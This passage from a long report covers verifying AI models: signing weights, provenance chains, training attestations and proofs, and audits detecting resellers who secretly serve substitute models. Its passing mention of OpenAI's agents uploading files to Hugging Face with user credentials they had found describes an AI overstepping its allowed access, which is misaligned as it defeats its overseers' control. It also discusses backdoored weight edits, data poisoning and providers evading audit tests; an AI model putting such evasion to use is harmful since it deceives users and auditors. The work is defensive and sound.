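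The team used its own verification program, not the OMS one, but it compares files with a signed manifest in the same way. It accepted the original model, rejected an altered one, and identified exactly the six tensors that had changed. To identify individual tensors, a verifier needs a hash for each of them, since a hash of a whole file shows only which file has changed.

As expected, the hash detected the change. A manifest has to include both the memory table and the main part of the model, because a check of either one alone would have accepted the backdoored model. This could matter for designs that let a company store the memory table separately from the rest of the model. Fogel and colleagues argue that companies often guard such storage less strictly because they expect to update it routinely.

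The OpenSSF Model Signing project lists four cases that its check can't catch. In the first, a publisher signs a model that is already malicious, knowingly or not. In the second, an attacker takes over the signing system and signs with the real key.

The third case is an attack on the build process that prepares the files for release. In 2020, intruders inserted malicious code into an update while the software company SolarWinds was building it. SolarWinds then signed the update itself, so no choice of key would have prevented the attack. (CoSAI inaccurately cites the incident as an example of a leaked signing key.) The fourth case is a change made after verification, for example in the memory of the machine that runs the model.

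Signing early reduces the third risk. CoSAI advises developers to sign once when training ends and again at publication, because an employee could tamper with the weights in between. A Lazarus-style edit during that period would make the two manifests differ. The Sigstore project wants training software such as PyTorch to sign a model automatically whenever it saves one. Google accepts that even automatic signing protects users only if nobody has compromised the training system.

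### Quantized and converted copies

A developer's signature doesn't cover copies that other people have quantized. The title of *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) sums up this problem. The signature check fails in the same way whether the conversion was honest or malicious.

CoSAI's solution is a chain of signatures. Suppose a volunteer quantizes a Qwen model. The volunteer first verifies Alibaba's signature on the original, whose root hash is A, and then signs a statement that he made a file with hash B from the model with hash A, using a named program and settings. A user who downloads the new file can check both signatures and see who was responsible for each step.

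The chain proves that the volunteer claimed to have made B from A, but he might have added a backdoor during the conversion. A user who doubts him can repeat the conversion with the stated settings and compare the hashes, if the program gives identical results each time. Otherwise, the user has to decide whether to trust him. According to CoSAI, every signature supports a claim by an identifiable party, and users stop trusting a party that makes a false claim. Losing trust is a weak deterrent for a volunteer who can open a new account under another name.

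The paper places such chains at the second of three levels of maturity. At the first, a signature links a model's files to the identity of the signer. At the second, signatures also link each model to the models and other materials it came from. At the third, developers add signed claims about how they trained and tested the model, and organisations enforce rules automatically, for example by refusing any model trained on data they don't trust. Version 1.1.1 of the OMS program, from October 2025, works at the first level, but its format has room for more claims later.

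A chain of signatures is complete only if everyone in it signs. A few repackaging groups account for a large share of Hugging Face downloads, so their cooperation would help a lot. The chain for a merged model needs a signature from the maker of every parent model. CoSAI expects many organisations to receive models from partners at lower levels, and says their software will have to verify whatever part of the record exists. The signed records also have to accompany the model when it is passed on. *Model Transfer and Attestation Lifecycle*, a proposal by ralphbean on the project's issue tracker, follows a model from training to Hugging Face and on to a company, and compares keeping each record in a separate file with collecting them all in one.

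Developers could avoid much of the problem by publishing and signing the most popular quantized versions themselves. But they can't do this for every adaptation, and many existing models have no signed history.

For those, a user can look for signs of ancestry in the weights. Cisco's Model Provenance Kit first compares the designs of two models, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026). If the result is inconclusive, the kit measures features of the weights that usually survive fine-tuning, such as the geometric relationships between the numbers that represent different tokens. This can expose a false claim about a model's origin, such as that it was trained from scratch, but it can't show that a copy is safe. A model with seven edited neurons would still closely resemble its base, and the kit would correctly report that the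 two are related.

### Who signs models

Nvidia has gone furthest in signing its models. Its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and calls NGC the first major hub to offer signatures. The catalogue marks signed models with a badge. To verify one, a user downloads the model, its signature and Nvidia's certificate, then runs the OMS program. The instructions tell the user to fetch the certificate from Nvidia's catalogue service, so an intruder who controlled that service could supply a false certificate along with a false model. A user who had saved the certificate earlier would notice the change.

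Nvidia's example of a signed model is Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature shows that the files are the ones Nvidia published, but users have to trust that Nvidia obtained them from Meta unaltered.

Google's hub, Kaggle, has tried a different approach, in which developers upload models as usual and the hub signs each one through Sigstore under the uploader's account name. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) says that Google integrated OMS into Kaggle, but then describes the work as an experiment and a prototype. HiddenLayer also wrote that Google was "prototyping" it.

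Automatic signing saves developers the effort that puts them off, but it gives weaker evidence. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) makes this point about software registries that sign whatever their users upload. The signature protects against later changes to the file, but an upload made with a stolen access token gets the same signature as a genuine one. If Hugging Face had signed uploads automatically in July, it would probably have signed anything that OpenAI's agents uploaded with the user credentials they had found. A developer who signs with a separate key before uploading avoids this weakness.

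In April 2025, Red Hat said it hoped for integration with Hugging Face. Without it, developers can still add a signature file to their repositories as they would any other file. Nvidia's purchase puts the largest hub under a company that already signs the models in its own catalogue. Maruseac and colleagues thank contributors from Google, Meta, Microsoft and IBM, but helping to write the standard does not commit those companies to signing their own releases.

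Nobody appears to have measured what share of public models are signed. Ordinary software offers a rough comparison. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) examined 5.87 billion commits in public code repositories and found signatures on 17.59 per cent of them, although programmers have been able to sign commits for many years. Nearly 99 per cent of the signed commits used PGP, an older system in which people manage their own keys. Only 0.02 per cent used certificates of the kind Sigstore issues.

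### Signatures that nobody checks

Signing every model would achieve little if users never verified the signatures. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, reports that people often ask what a signature adds when their software already pins a hash. He answers that the pinned file may have been wrong from the start, but concedes that signing has almost no visible benefit when nothing goes wrong. Few people will run a separate verification program for so little visible benefit, especially if it takes several minutes per model.

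Verification therefore has to happen automatically, and how much it protects users depends on who does it. In Kaggle's prototype, the hub checks each signature and displays the result. This catches files damaged or replaced in storage, but it doesn't protect against an intruder who controls the hub, because that intruder also controls the displayed result.

A company is better protected if its systems refuse to load a model without a valid signature from an approved signer. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) recommends checks when a model reaches a hub, when a company selects it for an application and when it is used to build another model. If most public models are unsigned, this rule would exclude most of the models the company might want. The company can instead examine a model once, sign its own copy, and allow its machines to load only copies with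 that signature. This requires nothing from the original developer and protects the model from then on, though it can't reveal a fault that was already present.

Signatures can also help after an attack, even if nobody checked them beforehand. Signed manifests from before May would have given Hugging Face the trustworthy hashes it needed for signed models after the July intrusion. The agents could have deleted the manifests from the hub, but one surviving copy of each, on anyone's computer, would have been enough to check the files.

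## Proving how a model was made: build records and verified training

A valid signature identifies who released a model, but not what went into it. The developer may have trained it on data other than what the documentation describes, skipped the advertised safety training, or started from somebody else's weights. To rule these out, a buyer needs evidence about the training. The simplest kind is a build attestation, a signed statement of the inputs and process used to produce a file. Stronger kinds let an outsider check the computation.

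### One model's path through Atlas

Many developers already log their training runs with programs such as Weights & Biases. Spoczynski and colleagues note that these logs are typically unauthenticated, so readers aren't protected if someone rewrites them. Their framework, Atlas, creates signed records during the work. A small program called the attestation client runs beside the training software. It hashes every file that enters or leaves a stage, records what the stage did, and signs the result.

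Suppose a company rents machines to fine-tune an open model on letters from its customers. The client would produce a chain of records like this one (the hashes are invented and shortened).

| Stage | Inputs | What the client notes | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data processing | Raw letters, a10c… | Filtering and other changes to the data | Dataset, b77e… |
| Training | Dataset, b77e…, and base model, c3d2… | Code, settings, changes in the weights | Fine-tuned model, d941… |
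| Evaluation | Model, d941…, and test questions, 6f08… | The tests and their settings | Scores, e05f… |
| Deployment | Model, d941… | Software and configuration of the machine | Running service |

Each record also includes the hashes of the records for its inputs, so nobody can replace the data-processing record without breaking its link to the training record. A protected area of the processor generates the signing key. This is meant to stop the rental company's staff from signing false records. The client then sends everything to a transparency log.

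To check the finished model, a customer or regulator first confirms that the expected parties signed the records and that the model's hash matches the known good value in the log. They then check that the recorded software and operations are the expected ones, and follow the chain back through earlier stages as far as their own policy requires. If an employee of the rental company had swapped the dataset between cleaning and training, the training record would list an input other than b77e… and the chain would break. The client also requests these checks before each stage begins, so it can catch a bad file before anyone trains on it.

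In results they describe as preliminary, Spoczynski and colleagues report that Atlas added less than 8 per cent overhead to training, mostly from generating the records. They tested it only on fine-tuning BERT, a small language model from 2018, and a model that ranks search results. The prototype's protected area is in the main processor, whereas developers pre-train large models on thousands of GPUs. The team leaves coordination between many machines to future work.

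Atlas protects least against a dishonest developer. Spoczynski and colleagues argue that the records would expose an undeclared input, but this works only for inputs that arrive separately at a monitored stage. If a developer mixed extra documents into the raw letters beforehand, the hash would correctly match the mixture and would not reveal the addition.

### Build levels and bills of materials

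SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), another OpenSSF project, grades how far users can trust the build record of an ordinary program. At level 1 a record exists, but its maker could have falsified it. At level 2 a hosted build service generates and signs the record. At level 3 the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key away from the people whose software it builds, so they can't forge a record. Atlas aims for a similar separation and adds protection against the service's own operators.

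Some developers have begun to use SLSA for fine-tuning. It works well for establishing who wrote a record, but less well for deciding what the record should contain. Unlike a program's source code, a training script of a few hundred lines explains little about the result, because most of a model's behaviour comes from the data. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) criticises SLSA and Sigstore for largely overlooking where data came from and how a model changed over time.

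An AI bill of materials is a structured list of what went into a model, such as its base model, datasets, software and settings. SPDX and CycloneDX, two widely used formats for listing the components of software, both now have versions for AI. If a dataset turns out to be faulty, a company that has these lists can search them to find every model that used it.

Neither format guarantees that the list is accurate. Someone who repackages a model can copy its bill of materials, delete the entry for an embarrassing dataset and publish the result, and an unsigned file will show no trace of the deletion. The original maker's signature would expose the change, but the maker can still be mistaken or lie. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) likewise acknowledges that the checks on its ledger of training steps establish that the record is intact, but not that the training was done correctly.

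Tan and colleagues want organisations to make such claims a condition of use. Their "promotion gate" checks a model before it enters an organisation's training or production systems, then admits, quarantines or blocks it. The gate looks for claims about training (data, code, settings, hardware) and about the release (file format, embedded code, scan results, required permissions), all tied to the hash of the exact file. If evidence is missing, the gate quarantines the model and a person reviews the case. In their worked example, the gate blocks a model only if further tests find a serious danger, such as an attempt to contact an outside server when the model is loaded in an isolated environment.

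Quarantine at least gives models without a signed history a chance of approval, but it could give reviewers more work than they can handle. Tan and colleagues plan to measure this workload, but their four-page paper reports no results. They also accept that a subtle backdoor can get through the gate.

### Re-running part of the training

A signed record is only a claim about what happened, but an outsider can test it by repeating some of the work. Repeating a full training run gives a different result, but repeating a few steps gives almost the same one if they start from the same weights and use the same data in the same order. Jia and colleagues used this in 2021 for a method called proof-of-learning, in which the trainer saves checkpoints and a verifier re-runs some of the training between them.

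Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, adapt the idea for scientists who want to check each other's models. The trainer first publishes a plan that fixes the data, the model design and the settings. During training, the trainer hashes the checkpoints into a tree and posts the top hash to a ledger that nobody can quietly edit. Only then does the verifier draw segments at random, so the trainer can't know in advance which ones to do honestly. If the trainer faked a share s of the segments and the verifier re-runs k of them, the chance of catching at least one fake is at least

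1 − (1 − s)^k.

| Share of segments faked | Segments to re-run for a 95 per cent chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These numbers don't depend on how many segments the run has, which helps with large models. A trainer who skipped half the work is easy to catch, but one who slipped in a few poisoned documents is harder to catch and falls near the bottom of the table. The formula also assumes that segments are completely fabricated, and a segment with one small change might end close enough to the honest result to pass.

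Nguyen and colleagues tested *SciCheck* on three small networks with 100,000 to 500,000 weights, and it wrongly rejected up to 4.4 per cent of honest runs. Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing as retraining the model, mostly because the verifier also trained a reference model and compared its statistics with the submitted run's. The segment check made most of the detections and took less than 1.5 seconds per submission. None of the statistical methods could distinguish an honest run from a fabricated one that copied genuine statistics.

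*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system for verifying training, tested on models with up to 2 billion weights. After every training step, the system multiplies each block of weights by a fixed, narrow matrix and hashes the product, which gives a quick fingerprint of the model. The fingerprint at the end of one step must match the one at the start of the next, so a false change made between steps should cause a mismatch. The system also replays about 1 per cent of the steps, which may expose a false change made within a step. Training the 2-billion-weight model took at most 1.19 times the usual time and 1.11 times the usual memory.

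At that rate, a developer who secretly added 250 poisoned documents, one per step, would go undetected with probability 0.99^250, or about 8 per cent. Putting them all into five steps would raise that to 95 per cent, though the model might not learn the backdoor in so few steps.

The weak point is that the replays run on the trainer's own computers. To stop the trainer from faking the results, Liu and Sharma put the checking code in a scrambled program and assume the trainer can't copy or alter its workings. A large developer with a strong motive and months to spare might be able to. Liu and Sharma also describe a cryptographic alternative that doesn't need this assumption, but they chose the scrambled program because it is faster.

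In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a check that requires less computation. A model briefly memorizes text it has just trained on, so each checkpoint should do unusually well on the data listed immediately before it in the trainer's log. Liu and Sharma object that the declared text produces this effect even if the trainer mixed in other data. In their comparison, the method was poor at detecting added data, which is the most important case for poisoning.

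### Why two chips give different answers

Re-running is harder because chips don't all produce identical numbers. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding 0.4 and 0.4 first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Different types of GPU split up long sums differently, and over many training steps the small discrepancies grow into visibly different models.

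One remedy is to tolerate small differences. *OVIG* (2026) compares gradients, the adjustments calculated at each training step, and accepts variation up to a limit set by measurement. But any tolerance makes some cheating possible. Nguyen and colleagues cite studies in which attackers constructed proof-of-learning logs that passed inspection and took less work to produce than honest training.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) instead describes a way to remove the numerical differences between chips. The trainer calculates each intermediate result with extra digits and then rounds it, which usually erases the difference. This fails when two chips' results fall on either side of a rounding boundary, such as 2.4999 and 2.5001, which round to 2 and 3. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded numbers near a boundary,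 and the auditor rounds them the same way.

This method gave identical weights on three types of Nvidia GPU, both for an image classifier with 23 million weights and for a fine-tuned language model with 117 million. The trainer needed 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times. The language model's log took up about 20 megabytes per step, although the auditor used it to correct only about twenty numbers.

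Identical weights have identical hashes, so two parties can find where their training runs diverged by comparing checkpoint hashes. If the hashes match at the halfway point, the runs diverged in the second half. With 1,000 checkpoints, about ten comparisons identify the interval where the runs diverged, and a judge has to repeat only that interval. *Verde* (2025) narrows the dispute further, to a single mathematical operation within a step. In Srivastava and colleagues' method, however, the auditor first has to repeat the entire training run. A company could afford that for a fine-tune it ordered, but few could afford it for the pre-training of a large model. The method also doesn't yet cover training across many machines.

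### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Re-running training always requires someone to see the weights and data. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by letting an outsider check that a computation was correct without seeing its secret inputs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains the main steps.

1. The trainer, or prover, rewrites the computation as equations between whole numbers. Functions that are awkward to write this way become look-ups in a fixed table.
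2. The prover commits to the weights, data and intermediate results by publishing short fingerprints of them. Changing any of these values afterwards would contradict the fingerprint.
3. The verifier issues random challenges. The prover answers them and shows that the answers agree with the committed values.

The proof converts the calculation into polynomials, which are expressions such as 3x² + 2x + 1. Random challenges work because two different polynomials of degree d have the same value at no more than d points. If a false claim produces a different polynomial from the true one, the two differ almost everywhere, so checking a random point will almost certainly expose the difference. In some of these systems, the point is typically chosen from among 10^77. One common technique reduces a claim about a sum of a billion terms to about 30 short rounds of these checks.

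The first proofs covered very small models. *zkDL* (2023) describes itself as the first zero-knowledge proof for deep learning training, and Garg and colleagues proved the training of a simple statistical model with about 1,000 weights that year. Kaizen (2024) proved the training of an image classifier. VeriLoRA is the largest proof of training steps that Xia and colleagues list, and it covers fine-tuning an adapter while the base model stays fixed. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) also proves adapter training. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead proves a finished model's score on a test.

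| System | What it proves | Weights | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One training step | 10.1 million | 882 seconds |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One step of adapter training | Not reported | 17 to 31 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | One step of adapter training | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds |
| *zkLLMPoT* | The score of a finished model | 1.1 to 13 billion | 41 to 131 seconds |

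Xia and colleagues warn against comparing such figures directly because the teams used different hardware, precision and text lengths. They say proving a training step with VeriLoRA takes about a thousand times as long as running it. At 249 seconds per step, proving a 1,000-step fine-tune would take almost three days on one GPU, which a bank or hospital might accept for an important model. Checking a proof is quick by comparison. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, a laptop verified the final proof for a complete fine-tuning run in 0.18 seconds.

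Pre-training changes every weight and takes far more steps than training an adapter. If proving it also took 1,000 times as long as the training itself, a three-month run would take 250 years to prove on the same machines. A June 2026 paper by Peigné, Nguyen and Wang is titled *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, but the large-model training proofs in Xia and colleagues' survey still cover only adapters.

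Liang and colleagues save time by proving only the model's test score and leaving out its training. The developer commits to the finished weights before the auditor chooses the test text, so the developer can't tune the model to the test. The developer then proves the model's score on that text. This would help a buyer who suspects an inflated benchmark result, but it provides no evidence about the training data, and a backdoored model would pass unless the auditor happened to include the trigger. The times are also estimates, which the team made by adding up measurements of individual operations on synthetic numbers.

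### An accurate record of poisoned data

Suppose a developer's web crawler collects 250 poisoned documents from public pages, as in the attack that Souly and colleagues studied. Atlas would hash the dataset with the poison in it. Re-running any segment of the training would reproduce the trainer's result, and a zero-knowledge proof of the whole run would be valid. None of these methods would detect the poisoning, because the developer did exactly what the records describe.

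The records become useful once somebody discovers poisoned data. A developer whose records identify every dataset by its hash can list the models that used the contaminated crawl, and makers of derived models can trace their own chains of records back to it. If the developer also saved checkpoints and the order of the data, it could find the point where training reached the first poisoned page, return to an earlier checkpoint and continue without those pages. That could take much less compute than starting again. Tan and colleagues expect good audit trails to make investigations faster and more reliable.

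A recall of this kind needs detailed records. A tree of hashes with a separate entry for each document can show whether a dataset contains a particular document, while a single hash of the whole dataset can do so only if somebody kept a copy to search. Liu and Sharma's system supports queries about whether training used a given sample. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a more private method, ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to its data and weights, proves that the weights came from training, and later answers auditors' questions about them. The example in Liang and colleagues' comparison has only 3.5 million weights and needs 328 seconds per training step.

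Nobody can delete a faulty open-weight model from the computers of everyone who downloaded it. A developer can at most publish the hashes of affected releases so that users can check their copies. Users of converted or merged versions can check theirs only if the people who made those versions also kept records.

### The objection about trade secrets

Developers have reason to resist such disclosure because a model's data and training methods may be worth more to a competitor than its code. Spoczynski and colleagues made confidentiality a requirement for Atlas. A verifier can compare hashes without seeing the files, and the developer can keep the data and weights encrypted. A hash of a large private dataset reveals practically nothing about its contents.

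Hashing alone may not keep short pieces of information secret. Tan and colleagues suggest hashing training settings such as the batch size and learning rate, but a competitor could hash every plausible combination and look for a match. Adding a long secret random number to the settings before hashing prevents this.

*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that zero-knowledge proofs hide the data and the model but not the training procedure, because the verifier has to know which procedure the proof is about. Re-running the training exposes even more, and Srivastava and colleagues accept that for closed models it works only with auditors whom the developer trusts with the weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests re-running parts of the training in a data centre that both sides trust.

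The objection is a good argument against publishing complete training records, but a weak one against keeping them. A developer can store the full log privately and publish only its hash on the day of release. If investigators ask for the log after an incident, they can check it against the hash to see whether anyone has changed it since.

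## Checking which model an online service runs

Signatures and training records describe files, but most people who use a language model never receive a file. They send text to an online service and get back an answer and the name of the model that supposedly wrote it. This is common even with open-weight models, because the largest ones need expensive machines. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, needs at least 16 GPUs to handle long texts (Wu, Ying and colleagues, *Ventor-QTest*, 2026). A company that hosts such a model can cut its costs by running a smaller model, an older version or a heavily quantized copy under the same name.

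### An audit of three resellers

OpenAI, Google and other developers don't sell their models in every country, and their prices are high for students and small laboratories. Resellers offer the same models without these restrictions. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 such resellers from the code behind 187 research papers. Individuals who disclose little about themselves run 15 of them, and four of the 17 had closed by the time the team finished writing.

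Between September and December 2025, the team tested three popular resellers, which it labels A, E and H. It compared eight models from each with the same models bought from their developers. It identified the models with LLMmap, a program that sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are closest. In 11 of the 24 cases (45.83 per cent), the closest match was a different model from the one on sale.

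| Model on sale | Reseller | Closest match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | A and E | GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model |
| GPT-4o-mini | H | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model |
| GPT-4o-mini | A | GPT-4o, its larger sibling |
| GPT-5-mini | H | GPT-5, its larger sibling |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | A and E | Gemini-2.5-flash, a newer version |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | A and H | DeepSeek-Chat, which answers without first reasoning at length |
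| DeepSeek-Chat | A | An earlier DeepSeek model |
| DeepSeek-Chat | H | Gemma-2-9B, a small open-weight model |

LLMmap's errors can't account for this many mismatches. In a trial where the researchers knew which model was running, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3 per cent of honest cases. At that rate, it would raise fewer than one false alarm in 24 on average.

Its guesses about what the resellers ran instead are less convincing. Four of the eleven matches are to a larger or newer model than the one on sale, and such a swap would be unlikely to save the reseller money. The match between GPT-5 and GLM-4-9B is also doubtful. The supposed GPT-5 at resellers A and E scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real one on AIME, the mathematics competition, and a model with 9 billion weights is very unlikely to score that high. LLMmap can only name models in its library, so it may have returned the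 closest one available. Zhang and colleagues accept that a match supports a claim of substitution but doesn't prove it.

The largest loss of quality occurred at three resellers whose model matched LLMmap's fingerprint for Gemini-2.5-flash. When bought from Google, Gemini-2.5-flash correctly answered 83.82 per cent of questions from MedQA, a test based on American medical licensing examinations. At all three resellers it scored about 37 per cent, and on a test of legal reasoning it lost 40 to 43 points. The team suspects that the resellers ran the real model but switched off or shortened its reasoning to save money. The three agreed with Google's answers on almost the same share of medical questions, between 49.57 and 49.65 per cent, so they may have had a common supplier or used the same setting.

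Reseller A's version of Gemini-2.5-pro lost 40 points on AIME, yet its fingerprint was correct. A second test, which looks for any statistical difference between two sets of answers, found none on the AIME questions. Customers who care about quality therefore have to measure it as well as check the model's identity.

Measuring quality alone would not have been enough either. Qwen2.5-7B, the apparent substitute for GPT-4o-mini at reseller H, scored 42.93 per cent on a set of difficult science questions, against 44.61 for the real GPT-4o-mini. The gap was wide only on AIME, at 3.33 against 14.44 per cent. Reseller H charged 9 per cent more than OpenAI for GPT-4o-mini, and across all 24 cases a higher price did not predict better answers.

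These figures don't extend to the other 14 resellers, let alone to established hosting companies. But established companies can deviate too. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) cites a study in which 11 of 31 commercial services for Meta's Llama models gave answers statistically inconsistent with the weights Meta released.

### Faults without fraud

A service can also give the wrong model's answers, or worse ones, by mistake. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's own service, disclosed by the company in 2025, that systematically prevented the model from choosing the most likely next token. Claude sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or wrote code with obvious syntax errors. The bug went undetected for weeks, although Anthropic had the correct weights, controlled the software and had good reason to want it to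 work.

Moonshot AI found a similar problem with other companies' services. It compared hosts of Kimi K2 with its own reference version by examining the model's tool calls, which are requests to other programs. Some hosts reached only 61 to 72 per cent similarity. The comparison used coarse statistics, and a host can score low without using different weights. Wu and colleagues list other causes, including how the software splits text into tokens and groups requests from several customers, and which settings it accepts.

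Customers often can't distinguish such faults from deliberate substitution. The cause matters for deciding whom to blame, but either way the service isn't running the model as its developer intended.

Occasional faults are especially awkward because a host may have hundreds of servers with only a few badly configured, so most answers are fine. Wu and colleagues examined seven services running DeepSeek models and found little connection between a service's deviations and its score on a test of separate science questions. On long command-line tasks, however, services with severe occasional deviations also had pass rates that fell as tasks required more output from the model. Seven services are too few to establish a cause, but the pattern is plausible. If 1 per cent of requests reach a faulty server, the chance of getting at least one bad answer rises from 1 per cent for a single question to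 63 per cent for an agent that makes 100 requests.

### Identifying a model by its random numbers

A black-box test uses only the questions sent to a service and the text that comes back. Bruckner's test relies on language models being bad at choosing at random. When he asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 all thirty times. Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47, Llama 3.3 favoured 53, and GPT-4o mostly alternated between 42, 37 and 57. These biases come from the training data and post-training, so another model is unlikely to have exactly the same ones.

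Bruckner used ten such requests, including a random colour, a random city and the toss of a coin, each in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, for a total of 40 combinations. For each combination, he counted how often a model gave each answer and compared the counts with those from a trusted copy. He measured the difference as a distance that is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. The typical distance was 0.075 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.489 between different models.

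With 15 answers to each of the 40 combinations, or 600 queries in total, the test rejected 7.3 per cent of genuine models and accepted 7.3 per cent of wrong ones. With only eight combinations, or about 120 queries, both error rates rose to 10.6 per cent. Each query produces a single word, so 240 queries cost between a few hundredths of a cent and a few cents. Bruckner spent $34.44 to collect 326,047 answers from 165 models.

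An error rate of 7 per cent is low enough for choosing which services to investigate, but too high to support an accusation. It was also measured under the easiest conditions, with the trusted and tested answers coming from the same mix of hosts. When the trusted copy ran at another company, the test became less accurate. Ten of 34 pairs of hosts that claimed to run the same model gave answers about as far apart as some pairs of different models. Nobody suspects Microsoft of substituting another model for GPT-4, yet the versions on its cloud service and from OpenAI were 0.392 apart.

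IRIS, a similar test from July 2026 that also asks for random numbers and strings, addresses providers that use a substitute model for only some answers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) reports that when a substitute wrote 30 per cent of the answers, IRIS detected it in 85 per cent of trials on average, with false alarms in 1.7 per cent of honest trials. These figures exclude pairs of models too similar for the test to separate. IRIS uses a small pilot on known models to calculate how many queries the real test will need. When the team compared different companies' copies of the same model, the test flagged 14 of 15 pairs, which the team attributed to differences in quantization and software. This sensitivity is useful to a buyer who wants bit-for-bit fidelity, but a buyer who only wants to catch fraud would have to investigate almost every host.

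### Providers that recognise the test

The more distinctive a test is, the more easily a dishonest provider can spot it. Somebody who asks for a random number 120 times is probably an auditor. The provider can send those requests to the real model and everything else to a cheaper one, and the service will pass every time. Wu and colleagues note that if the test questions are public, the provider can recognize them with a simple list. Keeping the questions secret only delays this, because a provider that repeatedly sees the same unusual questions can work out what they are for. Another study, which the IRIS team cites, found that a weaker model can be fine-tuned to imitate the real one's answers to identification tests.

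Bruckner replies that an auditor can ask for a random colour or city in endless ways, in many languages, and scatter these questions among ordinary requests. However, he did not test whether the fingerprint stays the same when the wording changes, and a provider might train a classifier to recognise all questions of this kind.

A better approach is to test with ordinary requests, so that the provider cannot recognise the audit. *API-TAIL* (2026) does this for open-weight models. The auditor runs the real weights on each returned answer to measure how improbable its words are under that model. Honest hosts use different settings, which tend to make all their answers somewhat more or less probable. The method first corrects for this overall shift, then counts the answers that still look odd. It raised false alarms in at most 6.9 per cent of audits of 26 services, which were presumed honest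 based only on their documentation and a short check.

### Recomputing an answer with a shared seed

All these tests compare statistical patterns, and many different answers fit the same pattern. *DiFR*, short for "divergence from reference", instead checks whether the model would have chosen the exact words of an answer. This check has to account for chance, because a language model chooses its words partly at random and will usually answer the same question differently the second time.

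However, a computer program calculates its random-looking numbers from a starting number, called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. If the provider uses a seed that the customer knows, a verifier can reproduce every random choice.

Karvonen and colleagues work with a common way of making these choices. For each possible next token i, the model calculates a logit, a number that is higher for more likely tokens. The program adds a random number g from a particular bell-like distribution and picks the token with the highest total:

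total for token i = logit for token i + T × g for token i.

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice. At T = 0 the program always picks the token with the highest logit. At T = 1 it picks each token with the probability the model gives it.

Suppose a model writing a weather report has produced the words "Tomorrow will be", the sampling temperature is 1, and there are only three possible next words. The verifier has the real weights and knows the seed. The provider has secretly used a 4-bit copy, whose logits differ slightly.

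| Next word | Random number from the seed | Real model: logit | Real model: total | 4-bit copy: logit | 4-bit copy: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | 0.2 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| cloudy | 1.1 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| wet | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

The real model thinks "sunny" more likely, but with this seed "cloudy" has the highest total, so an honest provider would return "cloudy". The 4-bit copy returns "sunny". The verifier sees only that word and doesn't know the provider's logits. It looks up both words in its own column of totals and subtracts:

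score = 3.7 (its own choice, "cloudy") − 3.2 (the provider's choice, "sunny") = 0.5.

The score would have been 0 if the provider had returned "cloudy" and 2.2, a more serious disagreement, if it had returned "wet". Some services also exclude very unlikely words. If the provider returns a word that the verifier's settings exclude, the score would be infinite, so the method caps it at a fixed maximum.

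The verifier repeats this for every token and averages the scores. Because it already has the full text, it can get the model's logits for all positions in a single pass, which typically processes tokens three to five times as fast as generating them one at a time. The provider does no extra work.

### Harmless numerical noise

An honest provider's output won't always match the verifier's, because chips round numbers differently and add them in different orders, which also makes training hard to repeat. The order can also depend on how many other customers' requests the chip is processing. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large Qwen model answered the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero, a setting that removes random sampling, and produced 80 different answers.

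In the weather example, such noise might change the provider's logits from 3.0 and 2.6 to 3.01 and 2.59. The totals would be 3.21 and 3.69, so "cloudy" would still win. Noise this small changes the choice only when two totals are nearly equal, and the score is then tiny, perhaps 0.01, so the method measures the size of a disagreement rather than just counting mismatches.

One different word can change the rest of an answer, so a single prompt can produce 80 answers. The verifier avoids this divergence by calculating each next choice from the words the provider returned.

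The team tested three open models with 8 to 30 billion weights, using about a million tokens for each setup. With Llama 3.1 8B, honest providers on different chips and software matched the verifier's choice for about 99 per cent of tokens, compared with 92 per cent for a 4-bit copy. A single mismatch is weak evidence, so the verifier needs many tokens. The table shows results for the hardest of the three models, Qwen3-30B. Each figure is the probability that a batch from the altered service gets a worse score than a batch from an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

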